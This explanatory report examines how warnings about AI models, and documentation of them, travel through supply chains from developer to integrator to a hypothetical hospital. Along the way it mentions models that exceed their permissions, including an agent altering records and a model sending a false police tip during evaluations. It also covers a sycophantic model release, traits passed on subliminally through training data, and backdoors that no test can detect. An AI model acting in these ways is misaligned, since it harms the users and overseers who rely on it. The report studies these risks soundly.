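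The effect has an important limit. Cloud and colleagues did not observe it when the teacher and student were built on different base models. A simplified version of their mathematical argument explains why. Suppose that both models start with the same weights and that training moves the teacher's weights by a small step d. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by roughly Jd, where J is a matrix that records how each output changes with each weight. If the student learns to copy that output, and squared error measures the mismatch, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and d is

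dᵀJᵀJd = ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0,

so copying never moves the student away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer, whatever the input was about. Models with different starting weights have different matrices, and the argument breaks down. It also applies only to small steps, and not to a teacher that gets its trait from a prompt, because a prompt leaves the weights unchanged.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that it appears reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and that researchers have also found it in two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-cost form of further training that adds a small number of weights and trains only those. Outsiders cannot easily check this for OpenAI's models, because the company does not disclose how its training service works. If the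 explanation is right, the risk would be greatest for anyone who adapts a model with LoRA, as an integrator may well do.

Suppose the developer of the summariser's model trained it on thousands of practice summaries written by an earlier model. The training documentation could correctly list the number of summaries, their subjects and the filters, and a reader who examined every summary might still not see a trait that the earlier model had passed on. Naming the earlier model in the documentation would help. If the two models are related and the earlier one has a known problem, the developer or the hospital can test the new one for it.

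Even testing cannot find some hidden behaviour. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect.

### The model alone and the finished product

A developer usually tests its model without the integrator's software. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that this testing can miss risks that arise when components interact. Using a borrowed comparison, they say AI products are often less like a salad, from which a diner can pick out an ingredient, than like a blended soup, in which nobody can tell which ingredient tastes wrong or whether the combination does.

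Neumann and Singh give the example of a support chatbot for a company's employees. A user writes that they are feeling overwhelmed, and a database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another firm's classifier labels this a mental health crisis, so the chatbot receives a crisis plan and answers accordingly, and the company ends up with a formal report on a passing moment of stress. Each component has done roughly what its maker intended. The example is hypothetical, and the paper is a conceptual argument that does not measure how often this happens. But the GPT-4o update was a real case in which changes that passed their tests separately caused trouble together, even though one company controlled all of them.

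The hospital's summariser could fail in the same way. Suppose the integrator's software cuts long notes into pieces of fixed length before sending them to the model. Sometimes a cut falls between "no" and "sign of a fracture". The model receives a piece that begins "sign of a fracture" and summarises it faithfully. The model's developer could test it on a million complete notes without seeing the error, and the integrator's software works as its programmer intended.

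Neumann and Singh stress that each party normally sees and controls only its own components. Open weights solve only part of this problem, because an auditor who can examine the model may still know nothing about the software around it. Risks are even harder to predict when agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps) choose their own tools as they work, because the product's components may then vary from one request to the next.

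This weakens the case for documentation and also for some upstream safeguards. Extra safety training would not restore a "no" that the model never received. The integrator is best placed to find the error by testing the whole product, and the hospital could also find it in a local evaluation. General advice from the developer to test with complete documents would help both, but they would have to do the testing themselves.

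### Whether safeguards do any better

Defenders of documentation can reply that developers also cannot build safeguards against risks they do not know about. This is largely true of targeted safeguards. Researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog say their case studies are useful because once developers can identify a concrete failure, such as an agent altering records, they can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. Similarly, developers cannot train a model not to drop negations until someone notices that it drops them. Until then, the error rate stays at R₀ with either the document or the safeguard, so documentation can replace the safeguard only in the sense that neither reduces errors.

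Other safeguards can work even when the developer has not identified the risk. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic's instructions to the model listed forbidden actions but omitted the one that caused the trouble. After the incidents, the company cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring worked. Without internet access, a model cannot submit a police tip or take other online actions that nobody thought to forbid. However, some of those tests used the internet on purpose to see how Claude handled real tasks, so Anthropic may now learn less from them.

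Deployers can also take some general precautions. A hospital, for example, can deny its summariser access to the web without consulting a model card. But it is much less able than the developer to notice rare faults. If its doctors read 200 summaries a week, a flaw that affects 1 in 10,000 summaries will appear about once a year, and they will probably take it for an isolated mistake. A developer that serves many hospitals through an API could see the pattern far sooner, if it looks for it and its contracts allow it to.

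Staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a few users before the rest, uses this advantage while limiting the number of people affected. It did not stop OpenAI from releasing a sycophantic model in April 2025. The company first tried the model on a small group of users in an A/B test, but it measured whether they liked the model, which is a poor way to detect flattery. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before release, and that it may let volunteers try some updates first and comment on them directly.

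Withdrawal works even when nobody foresaw the problem, as the GPT-4o case showed, but somebody must notice the problem first. Users and staff spotted the flattery within days, whereas the false police tip went unreported for almost 12 weeks. Withdrawal also affects customers who are using the model safely. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, which it had released days before. B2B News' *Anthropic suspends AI models after US security warning* (2026) reports that the order also affected Mythos 5, and that Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers. OECD's *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) classes the episode as a hazard, not an incident, because the risk was credible but no harm had occurred. A hospital whose summariser relied on one of these models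 would have lost it.

Access limits can be more selective. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had revoked one global telecom firm's access to Mythos. The White House had objected that an organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party could use the model. Anthropic could cut the firm off without predicting what it would do with the model.

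These measures all require the developer to control the model, and it loses that control once the integrator downloads the weights. If the developer later discovers a flaw, it can publish a corrected version and a warning, but the hospital stays exposed until the integrator acts on them.

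## What developers tell deployers, and what they leave out

If the developer of the summariser's model discovers that it drops negations, the hospital benefits only once somebody writes this down in useful detail. European law now sets a minimum for what developers must write, and several groups of researchers have measured how much developers publish.

### What EU law requires

Article 53 of the AI Act contains the duties of developers of general-purpose models. One duty is to keep a technical file, including the results of the developer's evaluations, for national authorities and for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A separate duty, in Article 53(1)(b), is to give documentation to integrators. It must help them understand the model's capabilities and limitations well enough to meet their own obligations, and it must contain at least the items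 in Annex XII. That list, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12* page reproduces, covers:

- the tasks the developer intends the model for, and the kinds of product that can include it
- the acceptable use policy, the licence, the release date and the means of distribution
- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the instructions, tools and infrastructure that an integrator needs to connect the model to other software
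- the type and origin of the data for training and testing, and how the developer curated it

The annex has no entry for test scores, error rates or known failures. A developer that knows its model drops negations could complete every item without mentioning the problem. An integrator who found out later would have to rely on the developer's general duty to explain the model's limitations, and the Act does not define how specific that explanation must be. Evaluation results belong in the authorities' file, so officials in Brussels may be able to read test results that the integrator's engineers have never seen.

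The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that developers can sign to show compliance, turns these lists into the *Model Documentation Form*. Oliver and Bommasani, in *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, introduce the form as a way to collect all the required information in one place. The form marks each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or integrators. Developers should send integrators the items marked for them without waiting for a request. The AI Office and national authorities receive theirs only if the AI Office asks, and it must state the legal basis and purpose of its request.

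The information that integrators do not get is roughly what Annex XI, the list for authorities, requires and Annex XII does not. Annex XI also covers how the developer obtained and selected its data, how it looked for biased or unsuitable sources, why it made its main design choices, and how much computing power and energy it used. The hospital would care most about the search for biased sources. If nearly all the medical text in the training data came from one country, for example, the summariser might make more mistakes with another country's abbreviations.

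The form has no column for deployers, so the hospital depends on whatever the integrator passes on. Signatories also do not have to publish the form. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency?* criticises this and proposes public reporting.

Article 53(2), which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, exempts developers from both documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights along with information on its architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, the exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The exemption makes some sense, because an integrator can examine an open model directly. But the weights alone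 don't show how often the model drops negations, so the integrator would have to run its own tests, perhaps repeating work that the developer has already done.

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) explains that the AI Office could enforce them only a year later for new models, and has to wait two years for models that were already on the market. An integrator whose summariser runs on a model from 2024 may therefore wait until August 2027 for documents that the AI Office can demand under threat of a fine. Most of the audits below describe what developers wrote before anyone could penalise them for writing too little. They also cover public documents, and an integrator may receive more in private.

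### What audits have found

Much of the research uses Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and anyone can read the model cards. A 2024 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 of these cards. Fewer than half of the models on the site had a card at the time, but those models accounted for about nine-tenths of downloads. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often.

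A larger audit followed in July 2026. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) started with 2.9 million public models on the site and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. For each one, a program read the model's public pages, wrote an AI bill of materials and scored its completeness out of 100. The score depends on how many of the expected fields are present in each of five weighted categories, and it is reduced by a percentage if important fields are missing.

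| Category | Examples of fields | Maximum points | Average completeness | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | File format, serial number | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | Supplier, purpose, field of use | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic information | Name, version, licence | 20 | 82% | 16.4 |
| Model card | Datasets, limitations, safety risks | 30 | 19.5% | 5.9 |
| External references | Links to code and papers | 10 | 68% | 6.8 |

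The points add up to 57, and deductions lower the average to 54.3. This average overstates how much the publishers had written, because the required fields describe the file rather than the model, and nearly every model received the same 28 points for the first two categories. All models scored between 46.6 and 68.7. Most of the variation came from the model card category, where the lists included a dataset for 39% of models, technical limitations for 17% and a safety risk assessment for 10%.

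The program probably caused part of the gap. Seven model card fields, including intended use and evaluation metrics, were blank for all 97,940 models. It is hard to believe that no publisher described an intended use, and a smaller audit of 100 Hugging Face cards found evaluation metrics in more than 90. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the program extracts information may affect which fields appear. Their 19.5% therefore better measures what a machine can recover from the cards than what a careful reader would find.

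However, the program cannot explain the differences between models. The list included technical limitations for 49% of models with both a research paper and a named dataset, 7% of models with neither, and under 3% of the 18,667 models that also lacked a licence. This suggests that some publishers document their models thoroughly and others hardly at all, as with the suppliers of chemical data sheets.

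In a smaller audit, *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) also scored 50 models, including those of the large companies from which a maker of medical software might buy. They gathered each model's public documents with a search engine and had three language models decide by majority vote whether the documents covered each topic in detail, mentioned it or left it out. Safety tests counted for 25% of the total score, and critical risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, counted for 20%. Leading developers, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, scored about 80%, while most others scored below 60%.

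The 50 models together lost the most points on deceptive behaviour (148), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116), out of a possible 200 on each topic (4 per model). For hallucinations, meaning statements that are false or that the model's source does not support, they earned only 76 points, or 38%. An integrator would most naturally look under this topic for information about dropped negations.

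The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023, scores large developers out of 100. The average was 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. These averages probably exaggerate the decline, because the 2025 edition asked new questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each.

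xAI therefore ranks near the top of one audit and at the bottom of the other. The audits measured different things. Mamirov and colleagues gave most weight to safety, and xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 concentrates on topics such as refusing harmful requests and resisting manipulation. The index also counts disclosure about the origins of the data and the consequences of release, and xAI disclosed little about either. A hospital could not learn from either score how well Grok summarises medical notes.

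Long reports can have gaps even on the subjects they emphasise. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with STREAM, a standard for describing tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. Each report had useful details that the others lacked, but all had weaknesses. They were generally poor at giving examples of the test material and at listing the conditions under which developers tried to draw out the model's full ability. Those conditions matter because a low score could mean that the model is harmless or that the developer did not try very hard.

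### What the hospital would look for

The gaps matter to the hospital only if it needs the missing information. The table compares the hospital's likely questions with the legal minimum and the audits.

| What the hospital wants to know | Listed in Annex XII? | What the audits found |
|---|---|---|
| Which model and version the product uses | Only the release date and related software versions | Erfan and colleagues: name and version for all models |
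| Whether the model is suitable for medical notes | Intended tasks | Mamirov and colleagues: unsuitable uses in about 60 of 100 cards |
| Whether notes like its own were in the training data | Type and origin of the data | Erfan and colleagues: a dataset for 39% of models |
| Known flaws, such as dropped negations | No | Erfan and colleagues: technical limitations for 17% |
| How often the model distorts its source | No | Mamirov and colleagues: 38% of the available points for hallucinations |

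The name and version are the easiest facts to find. The hospital could use them to look up a flaw that somebody else had published, but they don't describe the flaw. The information in the last two rows, which could change how doctors use the summaries, is missing more often, and the annex does not list it. A regulator could write a more specific list, as the US government did with the "source attributes" that certified health-record software must provide for predictive tools.

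Even the 17% is probably too optimistic for this purpose, because an audit that counts filled fields would include a card whose only stated limitation is that "the model may produce inaccurate information". The hospital needs something closer to "in 10,000 summaries of English discharge letters, 40 reversed a negative finding, mostly where the note used abbreviations". Staff could then check negative findings in heavily abbreviated notes first, whereas the general warning doesn't help them choose what to check. Mamirov and colleagues found the same problem in the 100 cards they examined, which often mentioned limitations, bias and safety tests but rarely gave details.

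### Whether the documents are true

A complete document can also be wrong, as some of the chemical data sheets were, or empty, or impossible to check.

Missing content is the easiest documentation fault to measure. In the study by Erfan and colleagues, nearly every bill of materials had something in the description field, but only 211 of the 97,940, or 0.22%, had a meaningful description rather than a placeholder. The program may have missed some descriptions that publishers wrote elsewhere on the page. But an integrator that relied on the files with placeholders to choose a model would learn nothing from the description field.

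False entries are harder to find, because someone has to compare the document with the model or its records. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, made that comparison for cards written by a language model. For 48 popular models with long, original cards, they gave the language model the associated papers and technical files and had it write new cards from a standard template. The new cards closely resembled the originals in meaning, and 26 of the 48 were entirely correct. The rest typically had one inaccurate section, usually because the language model had speculated or cited a source that did not support its statement.

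Errors in one section of about half the cards may be tolerable for a first draft. But the machine-written cards matched the originals least well in sections that require judgement, such as caveats and recommendations, where a hospital would look for warnings. The papers also contributed far more to the quality of the cards than the technical files did. If the developer never mentioned the dropped negations in a paper, the language model cannot learn about them from the configuration files. Automatic documentation could therefore raise completeness scores considerably while adding few warnings.

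The test scores in a model card are less reliable than they look, because they depend on the harness, the software that puts the questions to the model and marks its answers. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 in one report and 48.8 in another on the same multiple-choice test, MMLU, because the harnesses differed. Settings such as the wording of the prompt, or whether the program compares single letters or whole answers, can change a score this much without anyone making a mistake.

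Two teams could honestly report different rates of dropped negations for the same model because they count them differently. One might count an error whenever the word "no" disappears from a summary, while the other might have doctors read each summary. The doctors would not count a change from "no fracture" to "bones intact" as an error, but they might catch reversals that involve no missing word. A hospital could not tell which rate applied to its wards unless the model card described the method.

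In EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a public collection of test results from a coalition of researchers, 78% of results leave out at least one detail that another tester would need to repeat them. The most common omissions are the limit on answer length (77%) and the settings that control how the model chooses its words (76%). For a summariser, the length limit matters because a model that has to be brief will leave more out.

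Comparisons between models can also be unreliable. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models with open weights. In 22 of them, the developers had copied some or all of the rival models' scores from other reports, so a difference in scores might come from the models or from the way each team tested them. Only eight teams reran the rival models under a single setup, and only eight reports included any test by a third party. An integrator could therefore choose a model that scored highest only because its test setup was the most favourable.

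Researchers have begun to repair this. Ghosh described one joint effort, by the UK AI Security Institute and EvalEval, in *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (2026), published in September. The institute helped to develop Inspect, a framework for running tests, and Every Eval Ever can convert Inspect's logs and those of two other harnesses into a common format. By May 2026 the project had collected more than 200,000 results. Each record has fields for:

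- who ran the test: the developer, an independent party or the contributor of the record
- how the tester reached the model, since the same weights can behave differently on different companies' servers
- the settings, with any unknown setting marked as missing and not filled with a default
- what the score measures, and whether a high or a low number is better
- optionally, the individual questions and answers

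The project keeps conflicting scores side by side, so it could hold both LLaMA results and show why they differ. The optional last field would help a hospital most, because staff could read the summaries that the model got wrong. However, Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records, since a strict standard would exclude most existing results.

Having the code for a test is also not enough. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026), a census of the tests in Inspect's public collection, points out that drawing a conclusion from a test often depends on unwritten knowledge, such as how its maintainers handle missing answers. Even if an outsider reruns the developer's test on news articles and gets exactly the same score, the hospital knows that the developer reported it honestly but still does not know how the model handles medical notes.

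There is good evidence that developers report their test scores honestly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared developers' own scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with results from its own standardised tests. The comparison covered frontier models released between 2023 and 2025, usually one per developer. Most developers' scores were close to Epoch AI's, and it concluded that systematic exaggeration was rare. When developers leave out test settings, this is therefore more likely to be carelessness than fraud. But GPQA is a well-known test that outsiders can run, so a developer that inflated its score would probably be caught. Inflating scores would be easier on tests that developers design themselves.

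A post on the Alignment Forum, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argues that this freedom causes problems in tests for dangerous capabilities. It complains, for example, that Anthropic said its scores on certain tasks were not directly comparable with those of METR, an independent evaluator, but did not explain why. The post suggests that Anthropic had been less successful at drawing out the model's abilities, though it allows that there might be an innocent reason, and readers can't tell which is true without the explanation.

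### Popular models and trade secrets

Defenders of current practice can object, with good reason, that averages over Hugging Face are misleading because most organisations use a few popular models with much better documents. Toma and colleagues found a model card for 993 of the 1,000 most popular models on the site. In the bill-of-materials study, the 269 highest-scoring files came mostly from well-known families such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, and included some medical models. A hospital whose integrator uses one of these models is better off than the average score of 54.3 suggests.

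Popular models do not always have detailed cards, though. Of the 926 with a card in English, only 231 had at least 1,000 words of description. Even the 269 best files reached only 68.7 out of 100, which the scoring program classes as moderate, although some of the missing points come from fields that it never found for any model. Many of the files describe altered copies of models, such as versions compressed to run on smaller computers. The cards for these copies often extend the original model's card, whose test scores may be wrong for a compressed version.

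The system cards of the largest companies are far more thorough, but much of their detail concerns other risks. According to Mamirov and colleagues, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 includes tests by outside organisations, biological and cybersecurity assessments, and checks for deception and sycophancy. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5 covers the dangers of autonomous use, alignment efforts and the model's welfare. A government would want all this information. The hospital could use the results on hallucination and perhaps sycophancy, but would still have to guess how they apply to a doctor's abbreviations.

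The other defence is that some gaps protect trade secrets. Mamirov and colleagues accept that closed developers face a real conflict, because full disclosure could reveal their training methods, data sources or architecture to competitors. They also mention less respectable causes: good documentation is expensive, it requires cooperation between teams that usually work separately, and few outsiders have had the means to check it.

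*Article 53* of the EU AI Act protects legitimate secrets in two ways. Article 53(1)(b) preserves intellectual property and confidential business information when developers write documentation for integrators, and Article 53(7) requires anyone who obtains documentation under the article to follow the Act's confidentiality rules. Secrecy is therefore a weak reason for a developer to withhold documentation from the authorities, but a stronger reason to limit what it gives integrators. A developer with thousands of customers has to assume that a document sent to all of them will soon reach its competitors.

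But the argument applies to only some of what the hospital needs. The origin of the training data may well be a secret worth protecting, but the rate at which a model drops negations reveals almost nothing about how the developer built it, and any customer with enough notes and patience could measure it. Developers also have a sound reason to withhold the questions from some safety tests, since publishing them could help people with bad intentions or let future models train on the answers. A test of medical summaries raises only the second concern, which the developer could address by publishing the error rate and the method while keeping the notes private.

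A confidentiality agreement would let a developer share more with integrators without informing its competitors. But an integrator that has promised to keep the developer's test results secret may not be allowed to show them to the hospital.

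## How information travels through software and AI supply chains

A confidentiality agreement is only one thing that can stop a developer's warning from reaching the hospital. The warning has to pass to the integrator, sometimes through a cloud company that hosts the model, and then to the hospital. It also has to arrive undistorted and match the version the hospital is running. Software companies have faced this problem for much longer than AI companies, so there is more evidence about how well they handle it.

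### Buyers who cannot judge quality

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain what happens when sellers know more than buyers, a situation that economists call information asymmetry. The owner of a car knows whether it is a "lemon", American slang for a bad one, and the buyer does not. In one version of his model, cars are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and each car is worth half as much again to a buyer. Everyone would gain if all the cars changed hands. But at a price p of up to $2,000, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The average car on offer is then worth p/2 to its owner, and to a buyer it is worth

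1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p,

which is less than the price. Nobody buys, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, argued in 2001 that customers will not pay extra for secure software because they cannot see how carefully a company wrote its code. A company that takes the time to write careful code loses sales to rivals that release their products sooner.

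The same could happen to the summariser. If one integrator's product misleads a doctor in 10 of 10,000 summaries and a rival's does so in 40, but the hospital cannot tell which is safer, it will probably buy the cheaper one. Good documentation would solve this problem if the hospital could trust it, but the integrator with the worse product has less reason to pass on the developer's warning about dropped negations.

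Akerlof pointed out that buyers fall back on guarantees and brand names. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) found many businesses doing this when it asked 2,112 of them how much security mattered to them in buying software. In its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 22% said they considered security to a large extent, while 38% said it was not a major concern and that they bought from established companies.

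### What a component list can find

According to *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (2025), the US government recommends that a software bill of materials (SBOM) include each component's name, version, supplier and any other identifiers, the dependencies between components, and the SBOM's author and time of writing. A scanner can compare these entries with public databases of known flaws and warn the software's owner of a match.

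Log4j is the standard example used to argue for software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list the components in a product. Java programs use this free library to record events, and in December 2021 its maintainers disclosed a flaw that let an attacker take over a server by getting it to record a certain line of text. Many organisations didn't know whether they were affected, because Log4j was often inside another component of a product they had bought. A company with an up-to-date SBOM for each product could search for the library's name and the affected versions, while a company without them had to search its own machines or ask every supplier.

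An SBOM would have been much less use against the SolarWinds and XZ backdoors, which both came in official releases. In 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had broken into the system on which the American company SolarWinds built Orion, its network management product, and had added a backdoor to updates that SolarWinds signed and sent out as usual. In 2024 a programmer investigating slow logins found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. Someone who had spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust had put it into two releases.

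| Case | What was wrong | What the list shows before anyone finds the problem | What it shows afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log4j | An accidental flaw in a common library | The library and its version | Which products need the fix |
| SolarWinds | Hackers altered the product while the company was building it | Genuine components from a genuine supplier | Which systems run an affected release |
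| XZ Utils | A trusted contributor added a backdoor | An official release | Which systems run one of the two bad releases |

A component list therefore helps to deliver a warning that somebody has already published, but it does not help anyone discover the problem. The same would be true of an AI bill of materials in the case of the dropped negations.

### How accurate the lists are

A software bill of materials (SBOM) has to list a product's components accurately to be useful. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) examined 55,444 SBOMs that six tools produced for 3,287 real software projects, with a follow-up a year later. Agreement between tools about which packages a project contained was as low as 7.84% to 12.77% across programming languages, so two honest suppliers could provide lists for the same product that barely overlap. Results also often differed between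 versions of the same tool, and the tools identified packages' licences correctly less than 20% of the time.

*Beyond Compliance* (2026) found that the SBOMs generated automatically by GitHub, the main code-sharing website, left out the supplier and had incomplete version information. In the Log4j case, a company using a list without version numbers could have seen that it had the library but not whether it needed to act. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of earlier research, found that SBOM tools were often immature and inconsistent.

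Many tools list a product's components from a file that names only the packages a programmer asked for. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) instead used lock files, which record the exact versions installed, including packages that other packages brought in. Lock files can fill some of the gaps, but 92.0% of the warnings in the paper's case study were still false alarms, because scanners match version numbers without checking whether the product ever runs the flawed code.

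### Who should check the suppliers

For several years, US federal agencies had to obtain a signed attestation from software producers before using certain products (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) developed the attestation form, on which producers confirmed that they followed secure development practices. The form described how a company worked, not whether a given product was safe, so a producer with an undetected intruder in its systems could have signed in good faith.

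On 23 January 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) rescinded the requirement. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), OMB called the old rules "unproven and burdensome" and said they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still ask for the form or require producers by contract to supply a current SBOM on request, but they do not have to. The administration had already dropped a plan to write the attestations into federal procurement rules, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). Agency heads remain responsible for the security of the software on their agencies' networks, but they now get less standard information from suppliers.

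In its 2023 "secure by design" guidance, issued with partner agencies, CISA said that software makers should take responsibility for their customers' security. Makers have often sold products with weak default settings and a "hardening guide" that explained how to make them safe. CISA wanted makers to use safe settings by default and provide a "loosening guide" for customers with a good reason to relax them. This would protect customers who never read the manual.

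The UK survey supports CISA's premise that most customers cannot or will not do this work. It asked whether businesses had formally reviewed the cyber security risks from their suppliers:

| Size of business | Reviewed immediate suppliers | Reviewed the wider supply chain |
|---|---|---|
| Micro (1 to 9 employees) | 12% | 5% |
| Small | 22% | 10% |
| Medium | 30% | 13% |
| Large | 48% | 24% |
| All businesses | 15% | 6% |

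Micro businesses make up most of the total, and only 3% of them had someone in an IT role looking after security. A hospital is more like the large businesses, and DSIT found in interviews that organisations in highly regulated fields such as healthcare tended to take a more formal approach. But the developer of the summariser's model is part of the hospital's wider supply chain rather than an immediate supplier, and only about a quarter of large businesses had reviewed their wider supply chain.

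### Public warnings about AI models

A recent study of AI models comes close to a direct test of delivery, because somebody had already found the risk, written it down and published it. The security company Protect AI scans models on Hugging Face and keeps a public database of those it considers unsafe. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, took the 16,977 models flagged there as of January 2026 and searched for them in other people's work. They found:

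- 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in the code of at least one project on GitHub, with 21,313 references across 5,040 projects
- 185 software packages from projects that referred to a flagged model
- 419 further models that people had made by adapting a flagged one
- 1,239 web applications on Hugging Face that referred to a flagged model

Most of the flaws studied in detail involved file formats. Some formats for storing a model allow the file to contain instructions that run as soon as a program opens it, so an attacker who tampers with the file can take control of the computer that loads it.

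A reference to a flagged model in code is not always a danger. The flagged model with the most references, 976 in 350 projects, is a dummy that Hugging Face made for automated tests. The next most referenced is a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative. It had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects, including well-established ones. The study cannot show whether programmers ignored the warnings or chose the models before they were flagged. It also has no comparison group of unflagged models, so it cannot rule out that the warnings deterred some users.

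Nguyen and colleagues then looked at how programmers used the models. They excluded test files, which left 1,156 files from 817 projects, and used an algorithm to find recurring code structures. None of the 195 distinct patterns they found included a check of the model's origin or integrity, such as comparing the file's digital fingerprint with a published one. Some projects may run checks that are too rare to form a pattern. Where the code did test a condition before loading a model, the condition was usually practical, such as whether the file was already on the computer.

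The researchers also traced 533 places where code loaded a flagged file in a way that exposed the code to the reported flaw. In 261 of them, the programmer had omitted or switched off an available protection. In the other 272, the loading function had no such protection, so a programmer who knew about the warning would have had to use a different function or a different model.

In ordinary software, automatic tools can alert programmers when a JavaScript or Python project uses a package with a known flaw, and can suggest a fixed version. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models, so a warning stays on the model's page and in the database while copies spread elsewhere. If the hospital's integrator downloaded a model before Protect AI flagged it, nothing would prompt the integrator to check it again.

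The study also suggests a remedy that does not depend on delivering warnings. Many programming frameworks load models through the same few functions, so safer defaults in those functions would protect users of all these frameworks. This applies CISA's argument to AI, except that toolmakers would build the safeguard instead of the model's developer.

### What gets lost along the chain

Information can also change as it passes from one company to the next. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) studies this with explanations of automated decisions. In its example, one company's tool reads text from job applications, another scores the candidates, and an employer's hiring tool uses the score to recommend whom to hire. If a rejected applicant asks why, the employer cannot examine the other companies' models, so it has to combine their explanations with its own.

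The explanations in the study are estimates of how much a model's output changes when an input changes slightly. If a year of experience adds 2 points to one company's score, and each point adds 3 to the next company's rating, a year of experience adds 2 × 3 = 6 to the rating. The companies estimate these numbers by testing their models, and multiplying the estimates compounds their errors. In a chain of five companies that each overestimate by 10%, the final answer is 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61 times the true one. If the errors are random and independent, with a standard deviation of 10%, they partly cancel, but the final error still has a standard deviation of √(1.01⁵ − 1) ≈ 23%.

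Hopkins and colleagues proved a general version of this result. For d models in a line, let E_d be the average squared error of the explanation from the company furthest upstream, and E₁ that of the final explanation. Under certain assumptions about the models and the errors,

E₁ ≤ Cᵈ⁻¹E_d + K(1 + C + … + Cᵈ⁻²),

where C and K are constants that depend on how steeply the models respond to their inputs and how noisy the estimates are. If C is greater than 1, the limit on the error grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The researchers also showed that the limit is tight, so the error can grow that fast.

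They then tested the idea on small neural networks trained on artificial data with 12 input features. They arranged the networks in supply chains of different lengths, in which each company had one or more suppliers. In each of 50 trials, they compared two explanations for each of 100 inputs, one from somebody who could examine the whole chain and one that combined the suppliers' separate explanations. The two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions as the chains grew longer and as each company relied on more suppliers. An applicant who followed the combined explanation would have had to change more about their application to get a different decision.

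The networks were tiny, and the training conditions were not meant to be realistic. More importantly, a warning is not a numerical estimate, so the integrator could copy the sentence "this model sometimes drops negations in abbreviated notes" without introducing any error. But the integrator would often also have to work out what the flaw means for its own product, and the hospital would then have to turn the result into advice for its doctors. Each of these steps involves an estimate that the next organisation can't easily check.

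Licences test whether companies pass on text that they can copy word for word. Many AI licences restrict how people use a model, and some forbid using it to give medical advice. They commonly require anyone who builds on the model to pass the terms on. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced popular models into the code of applications and compared the models' licences with the applications' licences. Only 0.4% of the applications that used models with use restrictions kept a licence of that kind. Across all licences, 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and an application broke the model's terms. In 84.9% of these cases, a permissive licence, which lets people do almost anything with the software, had replaced an AI licence.

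The violation rate depends heavily on which licences are counted as compatible. On the same data, the European Commission's compatibility table gives a rate of 3.2% instead of 35.5%, because it does not account for the restrictions in AI licences. The results also rely on licence-detection software and on labels that developers sometimes get wrong. The 0.4% figure does not depend on the compatibility rules, however, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found a similar shift from restrictive to permissive licences as people adapted models on Hugging Face.

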